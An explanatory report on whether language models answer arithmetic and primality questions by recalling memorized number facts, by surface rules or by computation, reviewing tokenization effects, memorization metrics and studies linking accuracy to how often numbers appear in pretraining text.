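# Memorized number facts versus computation in language models' numerical answers

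## What is the difference between recalling a number fact and computing it?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by predicting text, including many questions about numbers. A model asked for 23 × 18 will probably answer 414. If asked whether 7,919 is prime, meaning that the only whole numbers that divide it evenly are 1 and itself, the model will probably say yes. Both answers are correct, but neither shows how the model reached it.

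A model that gives the product of 23 and 18 may have multiplied them or reproduced a line from a multiplication table. Recall is hard to rule out when a model says that 7,919 is prime, because 7,919 is the 1,000th prime and so the last entry in any list of the first thousand primes, a very common table. A person could check the answer by dividing 7,919 by each of the 23 primes up to its square root, from 2 to 83, and finding that none divides it evenly. A model that can look the number up in a stored list gives the same "yes" without doing any division, and a random guess would also be "yes" half the time.

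### How a language model handles numbers

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a little more probability. To answer a question, the trained model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training does not favour arithmetic over memory, because weights that store the answer to "23 × 18 =" reduce the prediction error as much as weights that compute it.

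A fixed rule splits text into tokens before the model receives it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. Many older models used byte pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. This treated numbers inconsistently. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) give the example of 710, which has its own token, while 711 does not. Many developers have since adopted regular rules for digits, but the rules differ. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) list the Qwen models among those that give each digit its own token, so 7919 becomes 7|9|1|9. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, which gives 791|9, and the token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) are consistent with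 the same grouping in two Claude models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that groups digits in threes from the right, which gives 7|919 and keeps the token boundaries at the same place values in every number.

The model receives 7,919 as one or more symbols, not as a quantity, and has to learn how to use their values from the surrounding text during training. How a number is split into symbols can by itself change the model's accuracy. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, written either as plain digits or with commas, which force the digits to be grouped from the right. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%.

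The tokenization rule also determines how much of the answer to 23 × 18 the model must produce in one step. With three-digit tokens, the model outputs 414 as a single token from a vocabulary that includes every number up to 999. With one token per digit, it must output the leading 4 first, although long multiplication on paper produces the last digit first.

Researchers often test models with few-shot prompts, which give some solved examples before the question. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked thousands of questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" after 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. The largest model they tested, GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, got 5.4% of the multiplications right with no examples and 35.9% with two. Its accuracy on additions rose from 1.6% to 88.2%. The model's weights did not change, and two examples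 are hardly enough to teach addition, so presumably the examples mostly brought out an ability, or a store of answers, that the model already had.

A model can also answer either in a single pass or with written-out working. In a single pass, it gives the answer without writing intermediate steps, so any work must happen inside the model while it produces the answer's few tokens. With written-out working, also called chain of thought, the model first writes steps such as 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 8 = 184, 230 + 184 = 414, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. Current "reasoning" models do this at length before they show an answer.

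The difference is large even for recent systems. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Addition went well with or without long working. On multiplication and division, no model that answered without it scored above 60% on a measure that is roughly the share of leading digits correct before the first error. Models with long working did much better, at a cost of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation. (Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule it out for the commercial ones.)

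Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compared Gemini 3 with minimal and high thinking. On numbers longer than the benchmark's standard range, accuracy was 63.4% with minimal thinking and 85.0% with high thinking. Within the standard range, minimal thinking did better, with 92.5% accuracy against 86.4%. Answers in the minimal setting still averaged 169 tokens, so some may have included intermediate steps, and the comparison does not cleanly separate single-pass answers from worked ones.

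### Recall, surface rules and computation

A model recalls a number fact when it gives an answer because training stored that answer with that particular number or problem. It computes the answer when it derives it from the digits by a procedure that also works for numbers not seen in training. A surface rule falls between the two. It is a quick, partial test that is often right but does not guarantee the correct answer.

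A surface rule for 23 × 18 might use only the last digit and the rough size. The product ends in 4 because 3 × 8 does, and it is somewhere near 400 because 20 × 20 is 400. That leaves 394, 404, 414 and 424 as good candidates, and a model that picks among them will be right some of the time and close nearly always. For primality, the simplest rule looks at the last digit. By this rule 7,919 might be prime, since it is odd and does not end in 5, but 7,921 passes the same test and is not prime, because it equals 89 × 89.

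Last-digit rules are easy for a model to learn. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on six-digit addition with three-digit tokens learned to represent a number's remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, which are enough for a last-digit rule. Models whose vocabulary gave most six-digit numbers their own token did not learn to represent these remainders.

The three routes lead to different expectations about accuracy:

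| Route | Numbers frequent in the corpus | Rare numbers | Numbers absent from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | High | Falls as the number of copies falls | No better than guessing |
| Surface rule | Middling; depends on the digits | The same, for similar digits | The same, for similar digits |
| Computation | High, if the procedure is sound | The same | The same, until the numbers get too long |

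Razeghi and colleagues base their argument on the contrast between the table's first and last rows. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well multiplying by 23 as by 24, whichever is more common in its corpus. Their study and later ones measure how far real models depart from this. In practice, the rows are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Ni points out that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate training text, and small and round numbers are also easier to calculate with. A model that computes, but not very well, may therefore do better on frequent numbers even without stored answers.

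Computation can also produce wrong answers, and the errors can follow a pattern. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems, written without commas, whose answers had more digits than either of the numbers added, and accuracy fell to 8.25%. In almost every failure, the first three digits, which form the first token of the answer, were correct and the fourth was wrong. They take this uniformity as a sign that the model follows a systematic but flawed procedure, and as evidence against loose matching to similar sums in the training text. That reading seems fair, and it means that a low score alone doesn't prove the model is recalling answers.

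A single calculation can use both recall and computation. Anyone who multiplies 23 by 18 on paper recalls that 8 × 3 is 24 and that 8 × 2 is 16, then carries and adds. The procedure counts as computation because it works for numbers the person has never multiplied before, but every step uses a memorized fact. A model's written-out working can also combine the two, and perhaps so can its internal processing when it answers in a single pass.

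Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found signs of such a mixture in the weights of the open model OLMo-2 7B. They ranked components of the weights by how much changing them affects the prediction error, averaged over many texts, and removed the lowest-ranked ones, which matter to a few texts and hardly at all to the rest. The edited model reproduced 3.4% of a set of memorized passages word for word, down from 99.9%. Its scores were 95 to 106% of their original level on logical reasoning, but 66 to 74% on arithmetic-heavy tests.

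In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the sums themselves may have been memorized, or that exact calculation may need narrow, specialized parts of the weights that the edit happened to remove. Their results don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that arithmetic in this model is closer to recitation than logical reasoning is.

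### A definition of memorization, and why it is hard to apply

A more exact notion comes from the theory of machine learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how much a model's success on one training example depends on that example having been in the training data:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $S$ is the training data, $A$ is the training procedure, $h$ is a model that the procedure produces, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same data without example $i$, which pairs a question $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$. The score is the models' accuracy on the example when it was in the training data minus their accuracy when it was left out. Suppose the example is the line "23 × 18 = 414". If 90% of models trained with the line answer correctly and 88% of models trained without it do too, the score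 is 0.02 and the line made almost no difference. If only 15% of models trained without the line answer correctly, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized when its score is above some fixed value such as 0.5.

Each score requires training many models from scratch, because training involves chance and comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that scores accurate to about 0.1 for a data set of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained models on random subsets of the data and compared, for each example, the models that had it with the models that did not. That still took 2,000 to 4,000 runs per data set, on image classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method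 to text with 400 models per data set, each of about 112 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Training a leading commercial model 400 times to learn whether it memorized a multiplication is unrealistic, and Tiwari and colleagues call the approach impractical for production models.

A second difficulty is that the definition removes only one example, but "7,919 is prime" occurs in many documents, and the model can learn it from any of them. Zhang and colleagues found that text with many near-copies in the training data generally gets a low score, since removing one copy changes little. A model could have learned that 7,919 is prime entirely from published tables, and each table would still score close to zero. A fair comparison leaves out every document that links 7,919 to primality. Even then, a low score would show only that the model did not need those documents, since it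 might have tested divisors or relied on the last digit.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no retraining. It compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening words with its probability after openings drawn at random from the corpus. The continuation counts as memorized only if its own opening makes it much more likely. This works well for filtering out stock phrases but helps little with arithmetic, because 414 is likely after "23 × 18 =" and unlikely after most other text whether the model recalled the product or computed it.

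### Why the difference matters

People use test scores to predict how a model will do on questions outside the test, but whether they can do so reliably depends on how the model got its answers. Imagine a model that has stored the first thousand primes and does nothing else. It can classify every number up to 7,919 correctly by checking whether it is on the list, but it has no information about 7,927, the next prime. This model would get full marks on a test confined to numbers below 7,919, and so would a model that carries out trial division.

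The distinction also affects what researchers should look for inside a model. If the model recalls that 7,919 is prime, its weights should link the number's tokens to that stored fact. If it computes, it should produce intermediate results, such as the partial products 230 and 184 on the way to 414, or the remainders of 7,919 on division by 7, 11 and 13. If it follows a surface rule, it may need only the last digit.

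## How closely does accuracy follow how often a number appears in the training text?

To compare a model's accuracy with how often numbers appear in its pretraining text, researchers need that text, and most developers keep theirs private. Razeghi and colleagues therefore tested three models that the research group EleutherAI had released along with their training text. The models were GPT-J-6B, which has about 6 billion weights, and the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B. All three were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 academic and professional sources.

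### Counting the numbers

Razeghi and colleagues counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, splitting the text at spaces. The count for 23 includes every use of the number, such as dates, ages and page numbers, so it does not show how often 23 appears in a multiplication. They also counted how often terms occur together within a window of five words. For the question "What is 23 times 18?", this gives three frequencies to compare with accuracy:

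- how often 23 occurs anywhere in the Pile
- how often 23 and 18 occur close together
- how often 23 and the answer, 414, occur close together

The counts for pairs ignore the order of the numbers and the words between them. A line from a multiplication table adds to the count for 23 and 18, but so does a reference to pages 18 and 23.

The study has eleven sets of questions. The addition and multiplication sets have 5,000 questions each, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. Two more sets use the same numbers but replace the operation with the symbol "#", so the model has to work out from the solved examples whether "#" means plus or times. The other seven sets ask for conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, and have 79 or 100 questions each. Razeghi and colleagues averaged the results over five random choices of solved examples for each number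 of examples in the prompt.

The study took its first numbers from the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus, because the models were expected to represent these reliably. Even the "rare" numbers in the study therefore occur millions of times. Since the study compares common numbers with extremely common ones, a low score on the less frequent group can't mean that those numbers barely appeared in the training text.

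### The performance gap

Razeghi and colleagues summarize the link between frequency and accuracy in one figure, the performance gap:

$$\Delta(\Omega)=\text{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%})-\text{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

Here $\Omega$ is the list of terms in a test, each with its frequency in the corpus and the model's accuracy on the questions that contain it. $\Omega_{>90\%}$ is the most frequent tenth of the list, $\Omega_{<10\%}$ is the least frequent tenth, and Acc is the average accuracy within each group.

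For a first number such as 23, the researchers count how often it occurs in the Pile, then ask the model for 23 × 1 through 23 × 50. The share of correct answers is the accuracy for 23. They do the same for every other first number and sort the results by frequency. There are about 100 first numbers, so each tenth contains about ten. If the model averaged 90% on the ten most frequent numbers and 15% on the ten least frequent, the gap would be 75 points. Accuracy can also differ widely between neighbouring numbers. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B's accuracies for 23 and 24 differ by more than 20 points.

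The gap ignores the middle 80% of the list, and its possible size depends on the model's overall accuracy. A model that gets every question right or every question wrong has a gap of zero. A model with an overall accuracy of 5% can't have a gap above 50 points, because even if all its correct answers fell in the most frequent tenth, it would have got only half of that tenth right. Gaps are therefore hard to compare between tasks of very different difficulty.

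### Results for GPT-J-6B

The table gives accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points, as Razeghi and colleagues report them.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
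| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication as "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication as "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition as "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition as "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

Multiplication with two examples has the largest gaps. The model got 35.9% right on average, but a gap of 89.9 points means that it got at least 89.9% right where the first number and the answer occur together most often, and at most 10.1% right where they occur together least often. With no examples, the model got only 5.4% of multiplications right, but its successes clustered in the same way. A gap of 30.8 points means that it got at least 30.8% right in the most frequent tenth, so that tenth alone accounts for more than half of the correct answers.

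Accuracy on addition is much more even, with a gap of only 16.8 points by frequency of the first number when the prompt includes two examples. GPT-J-6B evidently made few errors on most of the less frequent numbers.

The gaps for multiplication and addition are widest when the frequency count includes the answer. Recall of stored answers would produce this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty. Grouping questions by their first number averages over the same fifty values of the second number. When questions are grouped by pairs instead, easy ones, such as multiplications by 1 or 10, can fall into one tenth and hard ones into another. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

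With sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 88.6% of additions right when the operation was written as "plus", but only 26.2% when it was written as "#". The arithmetic is the same, so most of the extra errors presumably come from failing to identify the operation. The accuracy gap between common and rare first numbers also grew, from 16.4 to 38.5 points, even though failing to identify the operation should not depend on which numbers the question contains. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model may be matching patterns from its pretraining corpus instead of inferring the operation from the examples.

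They also report that the gap tends to grow with more examples in the prompt, which they take as a further sign that the examples direct the model towards patterns in the corpus. The evidence for this is mixed. In multiplication with "#", the gap by first number rose from 14.1 to 39.6 points, but accuracy also rose, from 3.1% to 11.0%, and at 3.1% accuracy the gap could not have exceeded 31 points. In ordinary multiplication, the gap by first number was slightly smaller with sixteen examples than with two.

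### Converting units of time

Converting between units of time should be easier than general multiplication, because each conversion always uses the same multiplier. Converting hours to minutes, for example, only requires multiplying by 60. The gaps below are based on how often the number and its unit, such as "24" and "hours", occur close together.

| Conversion | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
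|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In most of these tasks, the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers grew as accuracy rose, so the extra examples helped more with the frequent numbers. Individual figures are less reliable than those for arithmetic because a tenth of 100 questions is only ten. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, although accuracy stayed at about 28%. With no examples, one of the gaps for minutes to seconds was 12.5 points, which corresponds to a single correct answer out of 79.

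The results for converting decades to years were different. Accuracy reached 96.7% with four examples and 99.6% with eight, and at eight the gap was zero. A model can do this conversion by writing a 0 after the number, and Razeghi and colleagues think GPT-J-6B probably learned to do this for any number, though they add that they may have counted the wrong frequency for this task. A gap of zero is almost inevitable at 99.6% accuracy, but the model could not have reached that accuracy by succeeding only on the frequent numbers.

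Razeghi and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the gap alongside accuracy. They think a gap of zero may be necessary, but is not sufficient, to claim that a model reasons.

### The effect of training time and model size

The GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J-6B, and their correct answers were concentrated on the most frequent numbers. The models differ in design and in the order of their training data as well as in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

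In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) removed most of these differences by training models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights at different points in training. Researchers can therefore identify exactly what text a model had processed by any checkpoint and test what it could do at that point.

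Biderman and colleagues studied number frequency using models trained on a version of the Pile from which they had removed near-copies of documents. They asked the same kind of question as Razeghi and colleagues, with first numbers from 0 to 99 and second numbers from 1 to 50. They improved the method by counting a number's frequency at each checkpoint only in the text the model had processed by then, and by using solved examples in the prompt that had different digits from the number under test.

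The table below gives the gap by first number, in percentage points, for multiplication with four examples in the prompt. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion.

| Training step | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
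| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues say that accuracy abruptly begins to correlate with frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, in models of 2.8 billion weights or more. They describe the correlation as absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models. Their multiplication figures show an earlier and more gradual start, so 65,000 steps does not look like a threshold for that task. At 39,000 steps, the two larger models already had gaps of 29 to 34 points with four examples and 31 to 38 with sixteen. The gaps kept widening for most of the remaining training, although the 2.8-billion model's levelled off after 117,000 steps.

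The final figures agree well with the earlier study. GPT-J-6B had a gap of 70.8 points with four examples, between the 66.0 and 75.6 points of the Pythia models on either side of it in size. The gap therefore persisted despite a new training run, the removal of near-copies and a stricter choice of examples. But all of these models were trained on the Pile, so the agreement doesn't show that the same gap would appear with a different corpus.

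Low accuracy probably explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about small models. Razeghi and colleagues found that small models succeed only on frequent numbers, while Biderman and colleagues found little connection with frequency below 2.8 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues report that their models below 1 billion weights could not do addition well even with sixteen examples and at late checkpoints, however frequent the numbers were. A model with very few correct answers can't have a large accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, even if all of those answers involve common ones. Razeghi and colleagues also say that the effect is much weaker in the smaller models than in the larger ones. The 1-billion Pythia model's gap of 12.8 points is small in absolute terms, but a large share of its correct answers could still have involved the most frequent numbers.

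The same reasoning suggests that the gap should start near zero, when a model can do almost nothing, widen as the model learns to handle the frequent numbers, and close in much larger models that can handle the less frequent ones too. GPT-J-6B's results fit this pattern if its tasks are treated as stages of learning. The gap was 77.6 points for multiplication (35.9% accuracy), 16.8 points for addition (88.2%), and zero for converting decades to years (99.6%). If this is right, the Pythia models stopped training while their gaps were still wide, so their results do not show that frequency keeps mattering more as models grow.

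Experiments on other tasks support part of this account. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on a public corpus, to which they had added invented tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. To explain this, they analyse a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features, $N$. Each feature has a utility:

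$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ in the training data, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ measures how much feature $j$ contributes to solving that task. A model with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ with the highest utility. A small model therefore uses its capacity for frequent tasks, while a larger one also has room for some rare tasks.

Capacity also affects whether a model retains what it has learned from a rare task. Huang and colleagues found that small models learned a little from each rare example, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next rare example arrived. Larger models retained more and could build on it. None of this work tested arithmetic. But if multiplications with less frequent numbers behave like rare tasks, a larger model should eventually learn them, and the performance gap should shrink.

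### Newer models and recent claims

No one appears to have published a repeat of the number test on a recent model with open training data. The obvious candidates are the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 model families, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training text along with the weights. The evidence that arithmetic accuracy follows number frequency therefore still comes from models from 2021 to 2023, all trained on one corpus. Recent papers still rely on this evidence. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), for example, cites the 2022 study as a reason to control for number frequency when comparing numerical answers.

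In a 2026 survey, Ni makes the stronger claim that arithmetic accuracy correlates far more with the frequency of the numbers than with model size. Ni credits this finding to a 2023 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, which introduced BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of test tasks. But when describing BIG-bench, Ni mentions digit manipulation, modular arithmetic and magnitude comparisons, not counts of numbers in a corpus. The attribution is therefore unconfirmed, and the claim is not an established result.

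The two studies that counted numbers give this idea little support. Neither compares the strength of the two correlations, and the effects are hard to separate in the Pythia models. How much frequency matters evidently depends on the size of the model. At the end of training, with four examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 12.8 points in the model with 1 billion weights and 75.6 points in the model with 12 billion.

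In the most closely related recent work on OLMo 2, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare countries, films, people and other entities. For example, they asked whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the OLMo 2 corpus, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often will wrongly choose France. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested how well three factors predicted the model's choices: how often each name had appeared in its training so far, the order of the names in the question, and the true values.

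In the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, frequency was the strongest factor at the first public checkpoint in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Later, the order of the names tended to become the strongest factor, followed by the true values in the tasks that the model learned. For the question about area, the true values became important after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion model and after about 1 trillion in the 13-billion model. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never learned the task.

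In OLMo 2, the influence of frequency appears early and then fades, whereas in Pythia it grew almost to the end of training. The two studies measure different effects, a preference for familiar names as answers in OLMo 2 and better arithmetic with familiar numbers in Pythia. Training length may also matter, because Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which even the largest OLMo 2 model began to compare areas correctly. Longer training might have narrowed Pythia's accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, but no one has tested this.

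Chan and colleagues also tested cause and effect on a small scale by training models of 163 million weights on text in which every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for familiar names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. With ordinary text, the small models still did better late in training when the right answer was the more familiar name. A similar experiment with numbers would be much stronger evidence than a correlation, but researchers would have to vary how often numbers appear in the text without changing much else.

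Work on general test questions also supports a link between word frequency and accuracy. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora and compared word frequencies in each corpus with those in ten sets of test questions. In every set, accuracy was higher when the match was closer. They then filtered two of the corpora to match seven question sets more closely. With one of these corpora, accuracy on the seven sets rose as the match improved, while accuracy on four other sets showed no such trend. None of the question sets tested arithmetic.

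A low count doesn't always mean low accuracy. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), the open model OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star is in, although the star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. The least frequent numbers in the 2022 arithmetic study each occurred millions of times, yet GPT-J-6B got most multiplications with them wrong. A number's frequency alone is a poor guide to how much a model could have learned about that number's products.

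A repeat on a current model would need harder questions. Two-digit arithmetic is likely to be too easy for most of today's models, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers disappears near 100% accuracy, whatever its cause. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed sensitivity to the frequency of a task only on examples hard enough to bring its accuracy well below 100%. A result for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model might also not hold for others, because *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that it represents number tokens differently from the other open models covered in the paper.

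The counting would also have to cover more than the main pretraining text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an additional training stage of 100 billion tokens, about 19% of which come from synthetic mathematics datasets. Leaving out this stage could make a number seem rare even though it appeared in many worked calculations.

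## Does the link with frequency mean that the answers are memorized?

Recall would make accuracy rise with frequency, because a model is more likely to store a fact that appears many times in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that memorized training examples tend to strongly influence a model's predictions on similar test examples, but they make no causal claim. Inferring recall from the link with frequency requires assuming that frequent numbers occur in more solved problems, not just in more text, and that the model answers from those problems and doesn't benefit from familiar numbers in some other way.

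Little evidence supports the assumption that the solved problems appear in the training text. OpenAI searched the training text of GPT-3, its 2020 model, for phrases like "48 + 76 =" and "48 plus 76" and found few. It concluded that the model's arithmetic, which included 76.9% accuracy on two-digit additions without any examples in the prompt, probably did not come from memory. Razeghi and colleagues object that such a search is not enough to rule out memorization, since accuracy correlates even with the frequency of single numbers.

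The objection is a fair warning about exact-match searches, which would also miss a multiplication table laid out as a grid. But it weakens the case for recall too. If a corpus contains few worked problems, the many appearances of 24 in dates, ages and prices can't have taught the model that 24 × 18 is 432, though they may have taught it something else useful about 24.

Equal accuracy on frequent and rare numbers would not rule out recall either, because a model could store all 5,000 products in the 2022 test equally well. Earlier privacy research had shown that models can memorize even text that is rare in the corpus, including credit card numbers. This is one reason to agree with Razeghi and colleagues that equal accuracy is not sufficient evidence of reasoning. They suggest more tentatively that it may be necessary, but that holds only if problems with frequent numbers are no easier than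 problems with rare ones.

### Frequent numbers are often easier to calculate with

Razeghi and colleagues' comparison of 23 with 24 assumes that multiplying by them is equally hard. For a model that takes shortcuts, it isn't.

Every multiple of 24 ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, while a multiple of 23 can end in any digit. A model that gets the rough size of the answer right and guesses among the possible last digits is therefore twice as likely to be correct with 24. The number 24 also has eight divisors, which allow many shortcuts (24 × 18 is twice 12 × 18, for instance), while 23 is prime. Multiples of 24 also tend to be the product of more pairs of numbers. Six pairs of numbers below 100 multiply to 432 (24 × 18), but only three multiply to 414 (23 × 18). A model can therefore encounter 432 as the answer to more multiplications, and a partly random guess is more likely to be 432.

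The size of the numbers matters more when the comparison covers all first numbers up to 100. Small integers are the most common in ordinary text, so the most frequent tenth in the 2022 study is probably mostly single-digit numbers, and the least frequent tenth mostly larger numbers with no special use. If so, the accuracy gap is mostly between problems like 3 × 18 and problems like 83 × 18, which require an extra partial product and an extra addition. This would also help explain why the gap was so much wider for multiplication than for addition, where a second digit adds less work.

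Frequency may still have an effect of its own, and it is unknown how much of the 70- to 80-point gap these differences could explain.

### Does the model represent rare numbers less precisely?

Frequency could also affect accuracy through the way a model represents numbers. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of values learned during training. Training has fewer opportunities to adjust the embedding of a rare token. If the embedding of 83 is slightly off and resembles that of 82 or 84, a sound multiplication procedure may still return the wrong product. Accuracy would then rise with frequency even if the model had not memorized any answers.

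*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tests part of this idea on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers trained simple decoders to read a number's value from its embedding. They tested each decoder only on numbers it had not been trained on, so it could not succeed by learning a list. They also confirmed that the decoders failed completely on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers.

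The best decoder was based on the assumption that embeddings follow waves of different lengths, and it recovered the values almost perfectly in nearly every model. One wave might repeat every 10 numbers and so give the last digit, while a longer one gives the approximate size, and together they identify the number exactly. Earlier decoders were much less accurate, largely because they modelled the relationship between embedding and value as a straight line.

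The researchers then gave the models additions of numbers below 500 and subtractions of numbers below 1,000. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the question contained a number that the decoder had misread. The results varied widely:

| Model | Addition errors (% of questions) | Share of those errors with a misread number (%) | Subtraction errors (% of questions) | Share of those errors with a misread number (%) |
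|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 39.12 | 28.08 | 9.06 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 41.22 | 0.17 | 26.83 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 4.61 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 8.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These shares mean little without knowing what share of all questions contain a misread number. This can be calculated for Llama 3 1B, because the decoder misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The number 4 is the only one of these that could occur in the addition test. Additions containing it made up about 0.4% of the possible additions but 4.6% of the errors, so they went wrong more than ten times as often as average. In subtraction, questions containing a misread number made up about 0.6% of the possible questions and only 0.39% of the errors. Imprecise embeddings therefore seem to have affected this model's additions but not its subtractions.

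An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the decoder read them correctly, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. A poorly encoded number can therefore cause some wrong answers, although most of the errors remained after the correction.

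The study doesn't show that rarity causes the blur. It did not measure how often each number occurs in training text, and 0 and 4 are not rare. Good arithmetic also doesn't require embeddings that are clear by the decoder's standard. OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not fit the wave pattern, made errors on only 0.05% of additions. The study did not include GPT-J-6B, the model with the widest reported frequency gaps.

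Evidence that frequency affects a model's internal representations comes from a study of facts rather than numbers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examines 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For some kinds, a single linear formula converts the model's representation of any subject, such as a country, into a representation of the right answer, such as its largest city. The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the model's representation of one subject and checking whether the model then gave the answer for another.

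These formulas became highly reliable once the two halves of a fact had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The formulas' reliability correlated more strongly with how often the two halves occurred together (0.82) than with the individual frequency of either half.

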